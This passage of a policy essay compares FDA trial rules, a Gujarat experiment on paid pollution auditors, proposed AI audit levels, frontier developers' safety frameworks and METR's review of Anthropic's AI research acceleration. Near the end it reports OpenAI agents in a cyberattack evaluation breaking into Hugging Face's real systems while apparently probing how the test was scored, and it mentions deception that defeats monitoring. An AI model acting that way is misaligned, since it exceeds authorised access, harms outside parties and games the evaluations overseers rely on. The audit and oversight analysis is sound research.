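| Working drugs that a second trial would reject | 450 | 90 |

Somewhat more than half of drugs that enter phase 3 have succeeded there, so the first column is closer to the average, and the case for a single trial is reasonable for those drugs. The second column is closer to fields such as Alzheimer's disease, where most candidates have failed. Confirmatory evidence can lower the risk in both, but the FDA's own 22 cases show how often a convincing biological explanation has turned out to be wrong. Prasad and Makary partly allow for this, because the agency may still ask for two trials when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the trial measured only a short-term or indirect outcome.

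Requiring only one success also makes it more important to count the failures. If a company tests an inert drug seven times, it has a 16 percent chance of at least one success, compared with a 1.2 percent chance of at least two. The FDA would see the six failed trials, but its reviewers would have to treat them as evidence against the drug.

The change was smaller in practice than it sounds. Congress has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*, and BioPharma Dive notes that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had a single pivotal trial. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined approvals from 2016 to 2024 and found that the most common number of supporting studies fell to one in 2017. Companies also sponsored a growing share of the studies, while government-supported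 ones declined. When the FDA sees fewer trials and companies sponsor a larger share of them, it depends more on those companies' choices, even though its legal powers are the same.

It is uncertain whether the new default still stands. Former FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced it (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Representative Diana DeGette complained that researchers could not tell what was official policy when FDA leaders announced it in journal articles and podcasts (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Makary's temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, then promised to return to conventional methods, but did so in a private letter to DeGette (BioCentury, 2026, *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary's informal policy pronouncements*). RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in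 journal articles* described this as a retreat from policies the agency had issued in journals. The 1997 law remains in force either way.

### Two-month reviews and secret refusals

Makary also tried to speed up the reviews themselves. In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers for drugs that served aims such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. The FDA promised holders a decision within one to two months instead of the standard 10 to 12, according to the American Action Forum. It would have a team of doctors and scientists read the material and then hold a one-day meeting, modeled on the hospital panels that decide how to treat a cancer patient.

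Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" at a conference, RAPS reported. A letter from CSPI (2026), a consumer group, argued that the short reviews were dangerous and that officials could choose drugs for political reasons. The sponsorship studies don't measure political pressure of this kind, in which the favour would come from the government. An approval may also expose millions of people to a drug, whereas a hospital panel treats one patient and can change its decision the next week.

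The programme has awarded 22 vouchers, but none since Makary left. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the FDA had quietly shelved it, but the health department says the pilot continues (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). A newer pilot applies to an earlier stage, pairing companies with research institutions to start human trials sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*).

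The FDA has also gone back and forth on publishing its refusals. When it turns down an application, it sends the company a "complete response letter" with its reasons. For decades it kept these letters confidential, so investors and patients had to rely on the company's account. In 2015, FDA staff compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. Companies had issued no press release about 11 of the letters, and 13 of the press releases gave none of the FDA's reasons.

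In autumn 2025 the agency announced it would publish the letters as it sent them. It suspended the practice in April 2026 after an unnamed drug company petitioned against it, then posted 14 letters in July, according to Fierce Biotech. By November it appeared to have stopped again, Liu reported. Turner could compare the FDA's files with the journals because the agency publishes its reviews of drugs it has approved. Without the letters, outsiders have no similar way to check what a company says about a drug the FDA has refused.

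## A field experiment on outside auditors, and the proposals for AI audits

A regulator that cannot check a firm's work can require the firm to hire an outside auditor. The auditor has the skill and time that the regulator lacks, but its income usually depends on the firm it audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a randomised experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat to test how much this dependence matters.

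### The usual system

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, seeking to remedy failed inspections, ordered the plants most likely to pollute to submit a yearly audit. To comply, the plants in the experiment had to choose and pay a private audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the board.

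The rules for auditors looked strict. Each four-person team needed specified science and engineering degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. The board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

Few people believed the audit reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

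### The changed system

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
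- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest earned 40,000 or 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors.

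| Share of readings within the legal limit | Usual system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to repeat readings | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| False reports of compliance | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. If auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, then auditors under the usual system concealed or missed about two thirds of violations (28.8 out of 44.3), compared with about one in seven under the changed system (5.4 out of 38.5).

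The false readings clustered just below the legal limit. Under the usual system, 73 percent of auditors' readings for particulates from boilers were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with only 19 percent of the repeat readings. If plants had been aiming to just meet the limit, both sets would have shown the same cluster, so auditors must have invented many of the numbers. False readings were less common under the changed system, but 39 percent of auditors' readings still fell in that range, compared with 14 percent of the repeat readings.

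Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants in the changed system than at plants in the old one. These firms already knew how to measure pollution and reported it more honestly when their income didn't depend on the plant, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting better auditors.

Plants in the changed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations when the researchers measured emissions themselves about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from cleaner wastewater. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings cuts it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance.

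The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because the board punished them hardest. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of its actions against plants polluting at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of those against plants less than 50 percent over it. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was willing to act on them.

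### What the experiment isolates

Random assignment makes it very likely that the new system caused these changes, but it doesn't show which part of the system did. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. Without repeat checks, for instance, auditors could take the higher fee without doing better work. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had its own effect, but that comparison is between years, not randomly chosen groups.

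The experiment also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the engineering colleges might eventually have begun to collude with auditors. In each year, about 30 percent of the plants in the changed system filed no audit, often claiming that the requirement did not apply to them.

The experiment's greater limitation as a guide to AI is that Gujarat's auditors already had the skills they needed. They measured known pollutants with standard methods and compared the results with numerical limits the government had set. The board could interpret the results and had penalties ready, but it lacked reliable data on thousands of plants. The experiment shows that outside auditors can supply a regulator with evidence, but not that they can replace its judgement about what is dangerous.

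### Four levels of AI audit

The most detailed proposal for AI is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Several of its contributors work for organisations that already assess AI models, so they know the practical problems but also stand to gain from more demand for audits. The paper proposes that auditors with access to confidential information verify developers' claims about safety and security, and compare developers' practices with both their own policies and outside standards. It defines four levels of assurance, but its cost estimates are very uncertain.

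| Level | Typical length | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, tested from outside; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the inner workings of key systems; safety records; staff interviews | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
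| 3: high | Several years | Every model in full; authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | The same, with unannounced inspections and checks on computing hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In a level 1 audit, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. In a level 2 audit, they rerun some of the company's tests and check whether the model they examined is the one the public is using. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, though both might be ready in 2027 with enough investment.

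The proposal covers the whole company because the riskiest model may be one that only the company's own staff use. A certificate would also lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially. Such a rule would have mattered for the 737 MAX, whose safety assessment described an earlier version of the software than the FAA certified.

### Laws and bills on verification bodies

Legislators have mostly focused on who may act as an auditor. California enacted SB 813 on September 9, 2026. According to CalMatters' summary, a state agency must act by January 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (CalMatters 2026, *SB 813*). The state is also setting up a register of AI auditors (StateScoop 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Another California bill, the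 Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

According to *AI Regulatory Compliance in 2026* (Rieben, 2026), Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of AI safety measures, though only from 2028 and only for some companies. Virginia's two laws of April 2026 only order a study of verification bodies, according to *Virginia Becomes First State to Legislate Toward Independent AI Safety Verification* (Tech Jacks Solutions).

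Other proposals have not passed. Minnesota legislators introduced a licensing bill in March 2026 (LegiPlex, *Minnesota House Bill HF4544*, 2026). An Ohio bill would let the attorney general license verification bodies and revoke their licences. In *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations*, the state's Libertarian Party opposes the bill as government interference that may burden developers.

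On June 4, 2026, House members released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, led by a Republican and a Democrat. According to Airia, a software vendor, the draft would require large developers to undergo audits twice a year by state-licensed bodies. Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026) lists it as under deliberation.

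### The proposals against the experiment

| | Gujarat, usual system | Gujarat, changed system | Brundage and colleagues | SB 813, as summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | Plant | Researchers, at random | Usually the company, on standard terms | State decides who qualifies; no rule on assignment |
| Who pays? | Plant | Central fund | Company at first; someone else from level 3 | No rule |
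| Who rechecks? | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges | A new oversight body | No rule on repeating audits |
| Who sees the evidence? | Plant and regulator | Plant and regulator | Company in full; regulators in some cases; public gets a summary | State agency and legislature get yearly reports from each body |

Licensing alone would largely reproduce Gujarat's usual system. Auditors there were qualified and certified, and they could lose their certificates, but they still failed to report most violations. A state that licenses AI auditors but lets developers choose and pay them has little reason to expect better. California could still add rules on selection and payment, since its agency must consult working groups on standards and procedures.

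Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company, require cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and limit an auditor's dependence on any one client. They also want research into other sources of payment, such as insurers, an industry levy or a regulator-run fund, but don't choose one. The Gujarat results support a central fund, provided someone other than the developer picks the auditor. The fund would have to cover computing costs as well as fees. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that an outside inquiry into a hack by OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI paid for.

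Random assignment of auditors might need adapting for AI companies. Learning how an AI company works takes time, so changing auditors every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

AI audits would also need more frequent repeat checks. In Gujarat, colleges repeated 20 percent of readings, so an auditor who invented ten had an 89 percent chance that at least one would be repeated (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At the same rate, an AI auditor who files one misleading report a year would face only a 20 percent chance. Repeating every level 1 audit would bring the cost to between $600,000 and $1.2 million, which a leading developer could afford.

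An AI model is in one respect easier to recheck than a chimney, because a developer can keep an exact copy for a second team to test, whereas smoke changes from day to day. But disagreements between the teams are hard to interpret. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. If one team finds a dangerous ability and another doesn't, the second may have been dishonest or less skilled at drawing the ability out. Paying auditors to agree with a second team, as in Gujarat, could also discourage them from trying unusual tests, and two teams that use the same methods can miss the same danger.

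Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of US public companies. It could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access as the first, and others could measure how often auditors reach the same conclusion. This should be measured before auditors are paid bonuses for accuracy, because until auditors usually agree, a bonus would partly reward luck.

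The proposal needs a firmer rule on access to audit findings. The Gujarat board received every report, whereas Brundage and colleagues would send regulators the full version only "in some cases". A regulator cannot act on a danger that appears only in the company's copy. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) makes a related complaint about another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. Germer argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

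### Secrets, lawsuits and a shortage of auditors

Developers can reasonably object that deep access creates a security risk. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could run it without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors can work on company premises or on monitored devices, as advisers do when one company buys another. Software can also let outsiders test a model while each side keeps its secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. On-site work is therefore more realistic for now, though the company can more easily watch the tests and prepare for them next time.

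People also disagree about what developers should get in return for being audited. Under an early version of SB 813, courts hearing lawsuits over injuries or property damage would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This could encourage developers to volunteer for audits, but it would also make a lenient certifier more valuable to them and give them less reason to be careful, because they would expect to pay for less of the harm. The summary of the final law contains no such presumption. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad protection from liability in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for protection is strongest when users knowingly misuse a model in ways that even the best precautions could not prevent.

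They are more sympathetic to protecting auditors, who have far less money than developers and might refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit. The protection they suggest would apply only to auditors who follow established good practice.

The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI, and many other experts own shares in the companies. They propose training academics, bringing in accounting and computer security firms as subcontractors, and accrediting people at several levels of skill. That could soon provide enough people to inspect records and security. It will take longer to find people who can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Assigning auditors at random also offers less protection if only three or four organisations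 can do the work.

If audits are required before enough auditors exist, AI developers could end up buying cheap reports like those Gujarat's plants bought. Regulators could watch for this without AI expertise by comparing the price of an audit with the cost of the tests it is supposed to include. In Gujarat, the low price alone suggested that auditors were skipping measurements.

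## Documents and incidents: AI developers' own rules

An outside auditor needs a standard to judge a company against. For catastrophic AI risks, the most detailed standards are the companies' own frontier safety frameworks. Evidence on how well these work is recent and patchy. It comes from the frameworks and their revisions, a few outside reviews, and accidents that companies disclosed in 2026.

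### How developers came to write the standard

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic modeled its safety levels on those used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and promised stronger safeguards at each level. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical in four areas of danger. Under this framework, OpenAI would not release a model that rated above medium with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, defined "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without further protection.

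ARC Evals, an outside research group that later became METR, helped develop the idea and advised Anthropic on its first version, but each company decided which advice to take.

Governments then adopted the format. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company agreed to define the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies agreed to seek input from their home governments "as appropriate", but they set the thresholds themselves. Several missed the deadline, and the governments had no way to enforce it.

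All three pioneers have since made some of their promises depend on what their rivals do. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that it might not follow its own protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026, separating what it would do regardless of what others did from what it thought the industry should do.

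Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The problem is real, but a company that reasons this way must itself judge how dangerous its competitors are, and it benefits from judging them dangerous. A public rule would remove the problem by binding every developer at once. Anthropic reaches much the same conclusion, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough.

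### One threshold from definition to safeguard

Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development (R&D) covers AI that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. The company worries about this partly because faster AI research could bring every other danger sooner. Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, either of two conditions is enough to meet the threshold:

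- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to bring still more acceleration.

The normal rate is the fastest that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research or, if higher, the rate it would expect without such help. Suppose developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power, three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Double the rate would then mean an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9), as much as in two normal years.

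| Step | What the policy provides | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The two conditions above | Chief executive and "responsible scaling officer" propose; board approves |
| Test | No fixed test; staff assemble evidence in a risk report every three to six months | Anthropic's own experts |
| Decision | Whether the assessment is adequate, and whether to go ahead | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer |
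| Safeguard | Security research, logging and AI-assisted review of internal development, alignment tests, outside review of risk reports | Anthropic; a trust approves the choice of reviewer |
| Change | New version and list of changes, public by the date it takes effect | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer propose; board approves |

The responsible scaling officer is an employee who oversees the policy and decides how to interpret it. The trust is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to hold it to its public mission and which the board consults before changing the policy. The board and the trust normally learn of a decision to go ahead after the two executives have made it, but both must approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that rivals pose whether or not Anthropic proceeds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*,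 reads the company's share prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which would limit its power to check them.

Anthropic therefore carries out all four regulatory tasks itself. Outside reviewers can criticise its risk reports in public but cannot stop a release. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

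The safeguards have changed more than the procedure. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends stricter standards for this threshold to the industry but says it cannot commit to meeting them alone. These standards include security against most state-backed hackers and controls that even its chief executive could not get around. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor about to build one has contained the risk and Anthropic has not. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race.

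### How the threshold moved

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for AI that could dramatically accelerate progress.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not reach the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published the rewritten policy, which has no entry-level threshold. Anthropic says in version 3.4 that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements.

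The change removed less of a safeguard than it might seem, although it looks convenient for Anthropic. The main safeguard at the old threshold was a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing their own goals. The company had already promised such reports for all models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not they reached the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

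In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. It called the change minor, but the two readings set very different thresholds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If computing power stays the same, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so doubling researchers' productivity makes discoveries only about 1.4 times as fast. If discoveries and larger training runs contribute equally to progress, as in Anthropic's ninefold example, and training runs grow at their usual rate, overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast, the average of 1.4 and 1. On the productivity reading, Anthropic would therefore have reached the threshold when progress was about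 20 percent faster than normal, instead of 100 percent. The company says it had always meant the higher threshold.

In the July revision, Anthropic also specified that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up progress but something else slows it enough that the overall rate is constant or falling. Its reason is that the threshold is meant to detect AI improving itself at an accelerating pace, which the company has found difficult to define in measurable terms.

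Other companies may have revised their thresholds as often, for equally good reasons. A regulator would also struggle to define this danger, since nobody has done so before. But a regulator that redefined it four times in under two years would usually have to ask for comments and answer them, and it would not be deciding whether its own products could go on sale.

### What the EU, California and New York added

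Lawmakers built on the frameworks. As Schuett and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. In July 2025 independent experts completed a code of practice that developers can sign to show how they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

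Signatories must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory writes its own framework, defining levels of risk and explaining which it will accept. The signatory gives the full text to the Commission's AI Office and submits a report on each model when it puts the model on the market.

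California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which largely copies California's law, takes effect in January 2027. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have been the only rule in either state to set a standard for the model itself rather than the developer's documents, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it.

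| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state fixes | Which risks developers assess; duties to test, reduce risk and report | Topics a framework must cover; publication; incident reports, normally within 15 days | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| What it leaves to the developer | Risk levels, most test methods, choice of safeguards | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | Thresholds, tests and safeguards |
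| What it can verify | Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and run or commission its own tests | Whether the developer published a framework, followed it and told the truth; whistleblowers can help | The same, with a dedicated office in the state's financial regulator |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

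The Commission has been able to test models, fine developers and restrict sales only since August 2, 2026, so there is little experience of how these powers work in practice. In frontier AI, they are the closest equivalent to the FDA's ability to rerun a sponsor's analysis, except that a developer doesn't have to wait for approval. The Commission also needs people with the expertise to use these powers. METR, which several developers have allowed to examine their models, gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, so regulators can get some of the expertise they lack from outside.

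California's arrangement resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation without the approval stage. The state can punish a company for breaking its own rules but cannot reject them as too lax. This gives developers a reason to promise little, because a vague commitment is hard to break. Anthropic keeps a separate document for legal compliance, so most of the promises in its broader policy remain voluntary. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a developer at the $500 million minimum and negligible for the largest companies.

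State law does make lying riskier for AI developers. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. Officials can enforce both provisions without understanding the technology as well as the company does. A whistleblower could give investigators an internal message that contradicts a public report, and they could use it much as House staff used Boeing's messages about the 737 MAX.

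### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's claims several times before its largest assessment in autumn 2026. In March, METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear.

Its May review was much less favourable. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's February risk report adequately supported its conclusion about automated R&D. The report cited a survey of how employees used the company's models, but METR thought little could be learned from it because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are poor at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*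 notes that much of the evidence was not public, so a reader could not have made the same checks.

The November assessment took eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, and the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

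METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One public basis for the estimate is an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Analysis of the benchmark index | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
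| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible reasons why the figure was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

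Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them.

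The secrecy has a plausible justification, because a method for speeding up AI research is valuable to competitors and might increase the danger being assessed. But readers have to trust METR on the most important parts. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR wrote that readers would have to do so "much more than would be ideal". A regulator with a right to the full text would not have to trust METR in this way, and neither would a second auditor who repeated the work.

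### The factor of two

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public in a risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, where, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

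METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic's policy treats as an early warning. So the public wording understated both the acceleration and Anthropic's doubt about it.

Biased reporting tends to produce a cluster of results just on the favourable side of a limit, as with the boiler readings in Gujarat. A single estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 doesn't show that pattern, and an honest analyst could have arrived at it. A stronger criticism is that nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so when the company's own executives decided how to treat the uncertainty, they also decided whether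 the threshold had been met.

Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. After comparing the public version with Anthropic's policy, Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

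Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses this threshold. If the company met the threshold only because of models it expects to build, it could argue that no existing model is highly capable, so the review is not required. The responsible scaling officer settles such questions. Anthropic's next risk report, due by February 2027, should show which interpretation the company has chosen.

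### Do only developers understand the technology?

Schmidt argued in 2023 that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible. METR's work is a rough test of this claim because similar specialists made judgements with and without access to a developer's data.

Skilled outsiders without access missed something important that insiders knew. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the prominent independent AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. About six weeks before the assessment came out, Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

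After eleven weeks with Anthropic's data, a small outside team from METR reached an estimate close to the company's private one and identified a misleading sentence in the company's public report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, Brinsa reports. On this question, then, much of the insiders' advantage was access to data. But the insiders did not fully understand the acceleration themselves. McCandlish said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

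Cotra's analysis also shows what outsiders can do with a few published numbers. If training runs grow at the old pace and overall progress doubles, discoveries must come about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widened this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and how much of it AI caused. In Cotra's model, that requires 4 to 9 times as much research labour. Because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, Cotra guessed that AI was making researchers about 10 times as productive. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's model is simple, so the agreement may be partly luck. But an outsider had at least derived a figure that the company's employees found believable.

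A competent official might not be able to do the same. METR's researchers specialise in measuring AI capabilities, and its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. The researchers also depended on Anthropic for the evidence. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, Brinsa reports, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

Testing a model independently is harder than interpreting a company's data about it. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did so well that METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from these tests alone. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. METR drafted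 the summary, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final version.

The terms have varied widely between assessments. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report, working only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments and kept all their conclusions. Readers could learn this only because METR disclosed it. In an earlier pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

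Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and that developers can influence the timing and scope of assessments and the publication of findings. Companies that say no outsider understands their technology therefore partly control whether outsiders can learn about it. Outside reviews have also been useful to developers. Testers with deep access found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents that the company could then address.

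### Tests that reached the outside world

To test whether a model could carry out cyberattacks, AI developers ask it to attack simulated targets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in such a test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

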